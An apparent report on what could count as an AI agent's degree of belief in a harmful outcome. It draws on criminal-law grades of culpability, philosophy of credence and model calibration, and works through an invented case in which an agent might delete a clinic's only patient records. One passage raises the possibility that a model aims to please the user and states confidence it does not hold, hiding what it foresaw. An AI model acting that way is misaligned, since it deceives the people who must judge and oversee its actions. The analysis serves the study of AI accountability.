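# Which internal states count as an AI agent's credence in a harmful outcome

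## Why responsibility for risk depends on a degree of belief

In ethics and criminal law, how much someone is blamed for exposing others to a risk depends partly on how likely they thought the harm was. The same issue now arises for AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer as well as by writing text. An agent can delete files or move money, and when one of its actions does damage, people want to know whether the agent foresaw it. Answering that question requires identifying something that counts as the agent's degree of belief that the harm would occur. A language model has at least four candidates, and they can give different numbers for the same harm.

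How much we blame someone for an act can depend on what they believed when they did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John knew what the button did and that Mary was there, he is to blame for the injury. If he thought the button was a light switch, he seems not to be, unless the mistake was his own fault, for example because he had ignored a sign above it. We can add a third version, in which John suspected that the button might start the machine and pressed it anyway. Most people would blame him, though less than if he had known.

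### The legal grades of foresight

Criminal lawyers have named these differences. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute drafted for the US states, defines four states of mind in section 2.02. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the section is aimed mainly at legislatures, to persuade them to stop using words with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously". New York's definitions, which FindLaw reproduces as they stood in January 2026, follow the same pattern.

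The Code's highest grade, purpose, concerns what a person wants. He acts *purposely* if it is his "conscious object" to cause the result. The other grades concern what he believes. He acts *knowingly* if he is aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow from his conduct. He acts *recklessly* if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of the result, and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. He acts *negligently* if he "should be aware" of such a risk but fails to perceive it, and that failure is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. Knowledge and recklessness therefore require actual awareness, while negligence does not. When a criminal statute does not specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, so guilt ordinarily depends on awareness of the risk.

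A conviction can depend on whether the defendant was reckless or only negligent. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and several envisaged harm coming to her. A Colorado jury convicted him under a standard that asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court vacated the judgment because the state had not been required to show that he had any awareness that others could read the messages that way. Proof of recklessness would have been enough. Justice Kagan wrote for the Court that reckless defendants have done more than make a bad mistake, since they "have consciously accepted a substantial risk" of serious harm to someone else.

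The line between knowledge and recklessness is harder to apply. In *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017) cite earlier research in which people had trouble classifying defendants as knowing rather than reckless, even with instructions on the legal criteria. In their own experiment, they used machine learning on brain scans to predict with high accuracy which of the two states a participant was in. Accuracy depended on the size of the risks and on how much information participants had about them. The distinction may therefore correspond to a difference in people's brains, at least in the laboratory, even if observers struggle to identify it.

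An act that is highly likely to cause harm is reckless only if the risk is also unjustifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Model Penal Code's Reporter, who explains that someone serving a proper purpose, such as a surgeon, may create even a substantial risk without being reckless. English law is similar. *HIV Disclosure*, an article on the duties of doctors and patients, explains that a given chance of harm can be harder to justify when the harm is graver, and that courts sometimes punish people for taking quite small risks if their conduct has no social value. The probability of harm that matters therefore depends on what is at stake.

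It also matters when the belief exists. Under the standard doctrine, described in a criminal-law textbook section titled *§ 15.02 Temporal Concurrence*, the guilty state of mind must be present during the act, though the harm may come later. In the textbook's example, a woman plans to kill someone, abandons the plan, befriends him, and later kills him on a hunting trip through no fault of her own. She is not guilty of homicide because she no longer had the intention when she acted. Sugarman (2026), in *Connecting Mens Rea and Actus Reus*, argues that the state of mind and the act need not overlap in time, and that it is enough for the state of mind to cause the act in the right way. On either view, a belief that forms only after the damage does not make the earlier act reckless.

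The Code's "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations, so an AI agent would not be a defendant. Liability for what it does would fall on people, and much of that liability depends on what those people knew. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that developers have a duty to test a system extensively before release and are negligent if they don't. Once the system's track record is known, the question becomes how much risk is too much. For users, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) identifies foreseeability as the obstacle to finding them negligent, though that obstacle may shrink as the dangers of AI agents become common knowledge. The agent's own state matters for grading the agent's conduct, and this report uses the legal grades for that purpose, regardless of who is liable. According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*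 (2021), a court needs the agent's own model of the world as well as an objective one to separate the higher levels of intent from recklessness.

### Credence

The grades measure *credence*, which is a degree of belief in a proposition. It can be written as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). *Foresight* of a harm means having some credence, when acting, that the act will cause that harm.

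Plain belief is too coarse a measure for judging responsibility for risk. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, describes a physicist friend who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and also that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brakes every day but would not bet it on fusion, so the two beliefs must differ in strength. When she reads about new difficulties with reactor design, she still believes in fusion, but less confidently. A list of her beliefs would show neither difference, though differences of this kind separate careful decisions from reckless ones.

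Placani and Broadhead (2021) argue in *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree* that blame for imposing a risk should depend on the agent's own degree of belief, even though the real chance of harm is what endangers people, because that chance has no single value. Suppose that John holds a knife to Mary's throat, and that Mary is 34, a haemophiliac and an expert in jujitsu. The risk looks very high based on the statistics for haemophiliacs, lower based on those for women of her age and lower again based on those for jujitsu masters. There is no neutral way to choose between these groups, and it would be absurd for John's blame to vary with the choice. His degree of belief that he will harm her does not depend on that choice, and it is also closer to something he controls. Placani and Broadhead add that one can ask whether the belief was reasonable given his evidence, so their account can still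 cover negligence.

They also raise two problems for the proposal. If people base their credences on statistics, the difficulty about groups may return. And when someone wants the harm, his credence may hardly matter. A man who tries to blind his husband with a chemical seems equally blameworthy whether the only chemical he could buy had a 10% or a 60% chance of working. This second problem applies only to intended harm. The typical worry about an AI agent is that it does damage while pursuing some ordinary goal, and in such cases credence still matters.

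### How a language model produces text and takes actions

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It first converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, often dozens, each of which updates every token's list using information from the tokens before it. These intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. They contain the information the network has computed about the text so far, but no one can read it directly.

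From the activations at the last position, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

These are the *token probabilities*. The program that runs the model picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Training determines the network's internal settings. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text and then, usually, to give the kinds of answers they prefer.

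To make an agent, developers wrap this process in a program that gives the model a task and a description of the available tools, then checks its output for commands in a fixed format. When the model writes a command, such as one to list a folder's contents, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Many current models also write out some reasoning before each command. An agent's "act" is therefore producing the tokens that the program will execute, and "the time of acting" is the computation that leads up to them. An explanation that the agent writes after the command has run comes too late to be the belief behind the act, though it may be evidence of that belief.

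### The patient-records example

An invented case will serve to compare the measures. An agent has instructions to free disk space on a clinic's computer. It finds a large folder that may be a duplicate or may hold the only copy of the clinic's patient records, and it can delete the folder or leave it alone. A harmless deletion is worth 1, a harmful one costs L, and leaving the folder is worth 0. If p is the agent's credence that the deletion would be harmful, the expected value of deleting is

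(1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 1 − p(1 + L)

This is zero or more only when p is at most 1/(1 + L). When L is 9, deleting is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is at most 0.10. The threshold falls as the harm grows, from 0.50 at L = 1 to 0.01 at L = 99. These numbers are illustrative, and anyone who has worked in a clinic may well think 9 is far too low for the loss of its records.

The legal grades apply to the case roughly as follows. An agent that deletes the folder with a credence of 0.99 in the harm acts knowingly, or close to it. With a credence of 0.40, it takes a risk that the benefit does not justify, which is recklessness if the departure from proper conduct is gross enough. With a credence of 0.02, the deletion is within the threshold and, on these numbers, reasonable. If the agent never considered that the folder might hold patient records, although the file names made this plain,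 it is negligent. The Code attaches no figures to "practically certain" or "substantial", so it does not make 0.10 a legal boundary. For facts, as opposed to results, awareness of a "high probability" that the fact exists can count as knowledge under the Code, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. Here, that the folder is the only copy is a fact, and the loss of the records is a result.

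To keep the arithmetic simple, the example leaves out a third option, which is to look for a backup first. If a reliable check reduces the payoff by c, checking beats immediate deletion whenever pL is greater than c. With L at 9 and c at 0.1, that holds for any credence above about 0.011. A real agent that could check this easily would therefore face a much stricter standard than 0.10.

### Four candidate measures, and two ways to score them

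Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a credence, and there are four candidates for p. The *token probability* is the probability the model assigns to a particular next word, such as "yes" after the question whether the folder is the only copy. *Stated confidence* is the percentage or likelihood word the model gives when asked how sure it is. A *probe readout* is an estimate from a small separate model trained to predict something from the activations, such as whether a claim is true. The *choice-implied credence* is the one that would make the agent's choices reasonable given the gains and losses, so deletion at L = 9 implies a credence of 0.10 or less. Suppose the agent deletes the folder after stating a 5% chance of harm, while a probe on its activations gives 0.40. The deletion was reasonable if p is the stated confidence, but it looks reckless if p is the probe readout.

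Researchers score such measures in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% should be true. *Discrimination* is how well a score ranks true claims above false ones. The usual statistic, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

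A measure can have perfect calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose two of ten folders hold the only copy of something important. A measure that assigns 0.20 to every folder is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every folder gets the same value. Another measure assigns 0.60 to the two dangerous folders and 0.50 to the eight safe ones. Its AUROC is 1, but it is poorly calibrated because it assigns a 50% chance of harm to folders where no harm occurs. An agent that applied the 0.10 threshold to either measure would delete nothing and gain nothing. If someone first corrected the second measure's values against the true frequencies, the agent could use it to delete all eight safe folders, for a gain of 8.

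## What a state must do to count as a credence

The agent's credence in the harm could be the 5% it stated or the 0.40 the probe gave, depending on what a credence is. Some philosophers identify credences with patterns in what an agent would choose. Others think they are states inside the agent that help to cause its choices. Investigators who hold the first view will study what the agent does, while those who hold the second will also want to examine its activations.

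### Bets, interpretation and internal states

Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), and Bruno de Finetti (1937) gave the classic account, which measures a degree of belief by the bets a person would accept. For example, a ticket might pay 1 if deleting the clinic's folder destroys its only records, and nothing otherwise. An agent that would pay up to 0.25 for the ticket has a credence of 0.25 in the harm. The account also gives a reason to obey the rules of probability. If the same agent would pay up to 0.95 for a ticket that pays 1 if the deletion is harmless, it would pay 1.20 for the pair. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent is certain to lose 0.20.

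Ramsey knew that money is an imperfect measure, since people differ in how they value an extra dollar and in how much they like to gamble, so he worked out a version based on preferences in general. Leonard Savage later proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, exactly one set of credences represents it as maximising expected utility. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, call this approach behaviourist when it treats credences as merely constructs derived from preferences. They contrast it with mentalism, the view that credences are real mental states that combine with desires to cause behaviour. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, suggests that Ramsey and de Finetti may not have been behaviourists in this sense, and may have regarded credences as real mental states that they described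 in terms of behaviour.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to the betting account in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagine a Zen monk who is more confident of some things than of others but has no preferences. He will not bet on anything, yet he seems to have credences. They propose treating credence as a basic concept that we understand through its role in our theories, without defining it in other terms.

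A language model may be in a position like the monk's. People can be encouraged to report their credences honestly by paying them according to the Brier score. Someone who reports x receives 1 − (1 − x)² if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. A person whose credence is p therefore maximises their expected payment by reporting p. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that one can promise a model this payment but cannot deliver it, and that the model might not care about money even if one could. They concluded that behaviour provided too little evidence to identify a model's beliefs. That conclusion was more persuasive when models did little except answer questions. An agent that plans, runs commands and revises its plan provides much more behavioural evidence.

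Interpretivists hold that an agent's beliefs and desires are whichever ones, taken together, make the best sense of all its behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein apply this view, which they call interpretationism, to language models. It fits coding agents fairly well, since we naturally explain their work by what they take the code to contain and what they are trying to achieve. But their goals come from a user's instructions, and each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models is instability, because a small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does.

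The lack of memory matters little when judging a single act, since foresight requires a credence only at the time of acting. Instability is a more serious problem. If an agent spares the folder when told to "free some space" and deletes it when told to "clean up the disk", no single credence explains both choices unless the wording also changed its goal or its evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. Each session might be a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe. If the second reply is right, the model's own words are worse evidence of what it foresaw.

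Representationalists require an internal state that represents the harm and has the right effects on the agent's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think this view is easier to test on language models than on people, because researchers can inspect every activation. Representationalists and interpretivists can disagree about the clinic. Suppose the agent's activations represent the loss of the records as fairly likely, and it deletes the folder anyway, as it would delete anything. A representationalist could say it had a high credence that the records would be lost. An interpretivist could say either that its credence was low or that it did not care about the records. Its choices under different stakes may help to decide between these two explanations.

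### A 5% credence and a belief that the probability is 5%

Having a credence of 0.05 in a harm is different from believing that its probability is 5%. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) illustrate the distinction in *Are Language Models Rational?* with the belief that Paris is in France. Someone who holds this belief with 99% credence believes it very strongly, which is not the same as believing that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France.

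Lennertz discusses a case, due to Konek, in which a person's credence does not match her beliefs about probability. A well-informed mathematician tells Amy that her package arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Amy cannot tell whether the claim is true. She knows that her evidence settles the matter, so the probability of delivery on that evidence is either 0 or 1, and she should not believe that it is 0.5. It still seems reasonable for her to have a credence of about 0.5. The same could happen at the clinic if a log recorded that a backup exists if and only if a long calculation gives an even number. An agent that had not done the calculation could have a middling credence in the harm while ruling out every middling probability.

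Lennertz nevertheless defends the view that credences are thoughts about how strongly the evidence supports a claim. He argues that Amy can *accept* that the probability is 0.5, that is, rely on it in deciding what to do, without believing that it is true. The view easily explains why it is irrational to be 75% confident of both a claim and its negation, because the two thoughts contradict each other. His proposal may well rescue the theory, but it still distinguishes having a credence from believing a claim about probability. When an agent writes "there is a 5% chance of data loss", the sentence is about the files or the evidence. The agent may have copied the figure from a manual, and its credence could be quite different.

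### Keeling and Street's three claims

Researchers often report that a language model is, say, 75% confident of something. Keeling and Street argue that such reports are meant literally, that models plausibly have credences, and that current methods may still fail to measure them.

Keeling and Street argue for the literal reading because the reports look like descriptions and researchers support them with experiments. They reject reading "confidence" as shorthand for the probability of the next token, because researchers speak of confidence in claims about many things besides text. They also reject reading it as just a useful number that one can extract from a model, because many researchers say they want models that are honest about their own internal states. Some of these researchers warn that a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a well-calibrated person, which would not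 be a concern if they only wanted a useful number. The argument is convincing about the researchers they quote, though they allow that some engineers may only want a number that predicts errors. It does not show that the reports are true, since researchers can mean a claim literally and still be wrong.

Keeling and Street set aside models' own reports as evidence that they have credences, since training teaches models to imitate people who talk about being confident. They consider instead an inference to the best explanation. A model can navigate a simulated environment by text commands and then describe the layout. Internal degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this ability, but so might learned patterns in language. Probes add some support for credences, because they do better than chance at telling true statements from false ones. Keeling and Street reply that the states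 behind this success need not be beliefs. They might be desires that happen to correlate with the truth, or they might mark statements as true or false without any degrees of confidence.

Experiments can test both possibilities. Changing a desire should change what an agent pursues, while changing a belief should change how it pursues the same thing. If a state comes in degrees, its intermediate values should also affect what the agent does. For example, an agent at 0.05 should delete the folder when L is 9 (threshold 0.10) and leave it when L is 99 (threshold 0.01). Until someone shows such effects widely, "plausible but unproven" seems the right verdict on whether agents have credences.

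Keeling and Street doubt three methods of measuring a model's credence. One is to ask the model how confident it is. They object that a single answer is unreliable because the program draws the words at random, so the same model might have given a different figure. Randomness alone doesn't rule out measurement, since a noisy thermometer still measures temperature, and Keeling and Street accept that one could collect many answers and see where they cluster. But they find no reason to think that the cluster lies at the credence.

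Another problem with repeated sampling is that the user can change the result. Before turning scores into probabilities, the program divides them by a number called the *temperature*, T. Suppose that at T = 1 the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.10 and "no" 0.90 when asked whether the deletion would be harmful. The probability of "yes" falls to about 0.01 at T = 0.5 and rises to 0.25 at T = 2, although what the model has learned stays the same. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, normally 1, and sampling from the full list of tokens. That removes the distortion but does not show that the resulting frequencies are credences.

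Third, they object to inferring credences from token probabilities. Credences attach to propositions, so the inference needs a rule that connects tokens to propositions. Suppose the model is asked whether the deletion would be harmful, and the probabilities of its possible replies are 0.10 for "yes", 0.05 for other ways of agreeing, 0.35 for "no", 0.20 for "probably", and 0.30 for irrelevant replies.

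| Rule | Credence in the harm |
|---|---|
| Count only "yes" | 0.10 |
| Add up all ways of agreeing | 0.15 |
| Divide agreement by agreement plus disagreement | 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30 |
| The same, counting "probably" as agreement | 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.50 |

Keeling and Street reject the rules in the first three rows. Counting only "yes" ignores its synonyms, and adding the synonyms lets irrelevant replies lower the total. Dividing that total by agreement plus disagreement fixes this but ignores words such as "probably", which also express an attitude to the claim. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a hedge with the degree of confidence it expresses. Rewording the question can also change the result.

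Hofweber and colleagues define credence by the division rule and deliberately leave out hedges. They think that how strongly a model believes something is separate from whether its hedges match that strength, so hedges should not help determine the credence. This is a reasonable ground, but leaving out hedges discards a fifth of the probability in the example. They also restrict the definition to what they call revealed belief. The definition would not work for a model that could lie, which is a severe limit when investigating whether an agent concealed what it foresaw.

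For an agent, the text it was processing when it acted is a less arbitrary choice of wording. But that text rarely includes a yes-or-no question about harm, and adding one puts the agent in a different situation.

### Can a text predictor have beliefs?

According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the default sceptical position on whether models have beliefs is that ascribing beliefs to them is a category error caused by anthropomorphism. A milder sceptic accepts such talk as a useful fiction. They place Cappelen and Dever at the other extreme, for arguing that people ordinarily and literally say that models answer questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. If the sceptic is right, an agent cannot be reckless, because it has no credence in any harm. The agent may still contain information that should have led its developers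 to expect the harm.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that representing facts could help a language model to predict text about them, much as evolution selected humans for leaving descendants and we came to track the truth in some areas as a by-product. They are replying to the common sceptical argument that a language model only predicts the next token, which they say confuses what a system was optimised for with how it achieves that. Millière and Buckner make a similar reply and add that later training optimises models for more than prediction.

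Hofweber and colleagues argue that the states of a model that has only learned to predict text are more like imagining than belief. Being false is enough to make a belief defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The model's states only need to help it predict text, and a false but convenient picture of the world might do that very well. So even an accurate picture of the world inside such a model would not consist of beliefs. The norm of coherence would not apply either, since the model's task is to reproduce text full of contradictions.

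Hofweber and colleagues reach a different conclusion about models that developers have further trained to be truthful. Those models can acquire truth as an aim, as can models connected to the world through cameras and models whose developers chose the training text for its truth. Once a model aims at truth, its credences ought to obey the rules of probability. To support this, they rely on a result by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose inaccuracy is the squared distance between each credence and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Then for any set of credences that breaks the rules of probability, there is a set that obeys them and is more accurate however the facts turn out.

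The agent with the two tickets illustrates this. Its credences were 0.25 in harm and 0.95 in no harm. Compare an agent with 0.15 and 0.85:

| | Inaccuracy of 0.25 and 0.95 | Inaccuracy of 0.15 and 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion is harmful | 0.75² + 0.95² = 1.465 | 0.85² + 0.85² = 1.445 |
| Deletion is harmless | 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.065 | 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045 |

The coherent pair does better by 0.02 either way. No bets are needed, so the argument would apply even to the monk.

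It is unclear how far this argument extends. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human feedback may reward what raters believe rather than what is true. The argument is also in tension with the comparison to evolution. If truth's usefulness for predicting text does not make a model's states beliefs, its usefulness for finishing tasks should not either. Developers may train an agent largely by rewarding finished tasks. But evolution rewarded survival, so the same reasoning raises the question of how human states became beliefs. The argument shows that a model's training can matter to whether it has beliefs, but not that prediction alone could never produce them.

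### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what an internal state must do to be worth calling a belief, rather than what training aims at. They set four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose a probe gives a number for any claim about the clinic's computer, and we want to know whether those numbers reflect the agent's credences.

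*Accuracy* means that the numbers should be close to the truth on questions where the answer is known and the model should know it, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model succeeds at its tasks. Suppose the agent has just read a backup log. The state would pass if its number for "another copy exists" were high for the listed folders that the log showed had a copy and low for the rest. It would fail if the number depended on the folder's name instead of the log. Passing is not enough, since a state might track what most administrators would say, which matches the truth on easy questions. Some published probes did well on plain statements but failed on statements containing "not".

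*Coherence* requires the numbers to roughly obey logic and the rules of probability, and to stay the same when a claim is reworded. A state that gave 0.25 for harm and 0.75 for no harm would be coherent, but one that gave 0.25 and 0.95 would not. At the threshold of 0.10, a credence of 0.25 in harm weighs against deletion, while 0.95 for no harm implies a credence of only 0.05 in harm, which favours deletion. An investigator could then call the same deletion reckless or reasonable depending on which question she put to the probe. People are not perfectly coherent either, so a small gap would not disqualify a state. Coherence alone is also a weak test, because a state that tracks what most people in the West believe can be fairly coherent too.

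A state is *uniform* if one method of reading it works across subjects. For example, a probe fitted to claims about cities and animals should also correctly read the agent's states about files and backups, without a separate probe for claims about files. This is the most debatable of the four standards. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic because it concerns whether the state is useful to people studying the model, and they accept that a model might track the truth in different ways for different subjects. An agent whose credences about files took an unusual form would still have those credences, although it would be harder to prove that the agent foresaw the harm.

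*Use* requires the model to rely on the state as an agent relies on a belief. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations and checking whether behaviour changes. If an agent leaves the folder alone while the probe reads 0.40 but deletes it when researchers push the reading down to 0.02, the state passes. If changing the reading never changes what the agent does, the state fails, however accurate it is. The direction of change to expect depends on what the agent wants, since an agent intent on sabotage would become more inclined to delete the folder as the reading rose. Use is the most important standard for responsibility, because a state that plays no part in producing an act can hardly be the belief on which the agent acted.

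### Whether models follow the probability rules and the evidence

A model's incoherent answers might show that it fails to meet the norms of belief, or that it has faithfully learned from incoherent text. Hofweber and colleagues propose to distinguish these explanations by controlling the training text. They describe a companion experiment, published in 2024, in which Hase and colleagues trained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text with a measurable amount of incoherence. The model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was. Hofweber and colleagues take this as largely favourable to the idea that rational norms have some effect on models, but one would expect the same result from a system that simply learns its text well. When the experimenters edited the model to change particular beliefs, the results fell far short of what an ideal reasoner would do.

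A credence should also change in the right way as evidence comes in. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this with science questions, trivia and school mathematics. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o each question with no evidence and with several kinds of evidence, and recorded the answer, its accuracy and the model's confidence. For GPT-4o they used samples of 200. Good evidence should raise confidence, conflicting evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it alone. These are GPT-4o's results on the science questions:

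| Evidence supplied | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| Correct | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| Irrelevant | 0.861 | 0.700 |
| Conflicting | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| Correct, with some false sentences added | 0.977 | 0.905 |

Correct evidence raised confidence for both models on all three sets of questions. Irrelevant evidence lowered it, although it should have made no difference. Conflicting evidence had no reliable effect overall. Kim and colleagues found a significant drop only in GPT-4o's stated confidence. On the mathematics problems, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average confidence from 0.740 to 0.931, while accuracy fell from 0.078 to 0.023. Faulty working that ended in the right answer raised the same model's confidence to 0.988. In a separate test on the science questions, both models stated higher confidence when the evidence came from a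 better source or a controlled experiment, though their accuracy did not always improve.

The design has a weakness as a test of credence because it measures the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives, and the evidence can change that answer. In one illustration, a model that has read a false passage about chloroplasts answers "chloroplasts" with a confidence of 0.8. Its confidence in the original answer, "mitochondria", may have fallen sharply, which would be the correct response to evidence it had no reason to distrust, but the average does not show this. Both models are also long superseded, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents.

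A better test would keep the claim fixed and vary the evidence. Hofweber and colleagues doubted that norms for changing beliefs applied to the models of 2024, because it was unclear what would count as evidence for a model. For an agent that reads the output of its own commands, it seems fairly clear that this output counts. Suppose the agent's credence that the clinic's folder is the only copy is 0.40, and it then finds a log entry that is ten times as likely if a backup exists as if none does. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 0.40 to 0.60 by one tenth, so the credence should fall to about 0.06, below the 0.10 threshold. An irrelevant entry, such as one about the office printer, should leave the credence at 0.40.

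## Token probabilities

Suppose an investigator wants a number for the agent's credence that the clinic's folder is the only copy of its records. She copies the agent's session up to the deletion command, adds the question "Is this folder the only copy? Answer yes or no", and runs the network once without letting it write anything. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Say "yes" gets 0.5 and "no" gets 2.0.

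The softmax formula raises e to each score, which gives 1.65 for "yes" and 7.39 for "no". Suppose the same step for all the other tokens gives a further 6.00 in total. The sum is then 15.04, so "yes" has a probability of 0.11, "no" has 0.49, and the remaining 0.40 is spread over words that don't answer the question. The investigator leaves those out and *renormalises*, dividing the probability of "yes" by the total for the two answers. The other tokens cancel out of this division, so she could also have worked directly from the two scores:

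exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(2.0)) = 1.65 / 9.04 = 0.18

Only the difference between the scores, −1.5, affects the result. If she first divides both scores by a temperature of 2, they become 0.25 and 1.0, and the same calculation gives 1.28 / 4.00 = 0.32. Both this probability and the original one are above the 0.10 threshold for deleting the folder at L = 9. But a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the operator's choice of temperature can determine whether the deletion looks reckless.

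Probably neither 0.18 nor 0.32 is the agent's own credence. Keeling and Street suggest using the training temperature, which favours 0.18, but later training weakens the case for it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues examined a model that had been trained further on human feedback. Its probabilities looked badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on several tests. The same correction would turn 0.18 into 0.35. But confirming that a correction works requires checking the model's answers against the truth, which the agent could not do when it acted. The network itself supplies only the difference of −1.5, which favours "no" at every temperature. Converting that difference into a probability requires a temperature chosen from outside the network.

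### Longer answers, "True", and repeated samples

The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before it. If a four-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the whole answer has a probability of 0.24. Long answers get low probabilities whether or not they are true, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. In this example, it is the fourth root of 0.24, or 0.70. The geometric mean removes the penalty for length, but it is not the probability of any event.

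In another method, Kadavath and colleagues show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "True". This measurement uses the probability of only one token, however long the answer is.

One can also ask the question many times and count the answers. For a one-word answer, the frequency of "yes" approaches its token probability as the samples increase, so counting gives the same number with added noise. With a true value of 0.18 and 100 samples, the count will usually fall between about 10 and 26. Sampling settings also affect the count. Keeling and Street point out that many programs draw only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes some limit. With a limit of 0.8, a "no" at 0.82 is the only token in the set, so "yes" never appears.

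When the model reasons in writing before it answers, the frequency of "yes" over many runs can differ from the probability of "yes" in any one run. Suppose that in half the runs the model reasons that a backup probably exists, and "yes" then has a probability of 0.02. In the other half it doesn't reach that idea, and "yes" has a probability of 0.34. The frequency over many runs is 0.18, but no single run has that probability just before the answer. For judging foresight, the relevant figure is the one from the run in which the agent deleted the folder.

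A model that can describe a distribution correctly may still fail to sample from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared three models trained to follow instructions with their *base models*, which had only learned to predict text. It measured how far their answers strayed from five target distributions, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The instruction-trained models were worse than their base models by 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34 on average, and the base models were unreliable too. An agent could therefore represent the chance of harm as 18% without answering "yes" in 18% of samples.

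### Wording and order

The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on all the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this effect by keeping each answer fixed and changing only the prompt. Across five open models and four sets of questions, they took the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities. These means averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had produced the answers by asking for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

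The prompt changed the ranking of the answers as well as stretching the scale, so rescaling the probabilities cannot fully correct for its effect. The average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction, and moving the marker "Answer:" had little effect. Kim and Kang conclude that no context is a neutral baseline, and they recommend reading the probability in the prompt where it will be used. For an agent, that would be the session in which it acted, though the investigator must still add her question to it.

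Reordering the options can also change the probability. Suppose the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is −1.0 when "yes" comes first and −2.0 when "no" does. The probabilities of "yes" are then 0.27 and 0.12. Averaging them gives 0.19, while averaging the score differences first gives 0.18. That discrepancy is harmless here, but the gap between 0.27 and 0.12 is more worrying because the evidence about the folder was identical. Including or excluding synonyms of "yes" and "no" can change the probability further.

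Later training may cause some of a model's sensitivity to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. The chat version's answers varied more across paraphrases. The base model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases, so averaging over several improved it little.

### The next word, the claim and the act

A probability read from a model could be about at least three things, and the differences matter for determining what an agent foresaw.

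| Probability of | At the clinic | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| A word | The next token is "yes" | How often "yes" follows such text |
| A claim | The folder is the only copy | How often such folders are the only copy |
| An act | The agent deletes the folder | How often it does so over repeated runs |

The formula gives word probabilities directly. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that it is a mistake to treat these as probabilities of events. Their example is a biased coin; say it lands heads 70% of the time. A model that continues a story about a toss should write "heads" as often as the word appears in such stories, which may be more than 70% of the time if people like writing about heads. A model that has to predict the toss as accurately as possible should output "heads" every time, so its probability for the word is 1. Only a model that reports the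 coin's chance of landing heads needs to produce the figure 0.7.

One source of error is what people choose to write about. Wagner and Abend mention earlier work in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely say that a banana is yellow. Estimates of harm could be skewed in a similar way, because people write about the deletion that destroyed a company's files and not about the thousands that freed some space. A model that simply continued such text might assign too high a probability to disaster.

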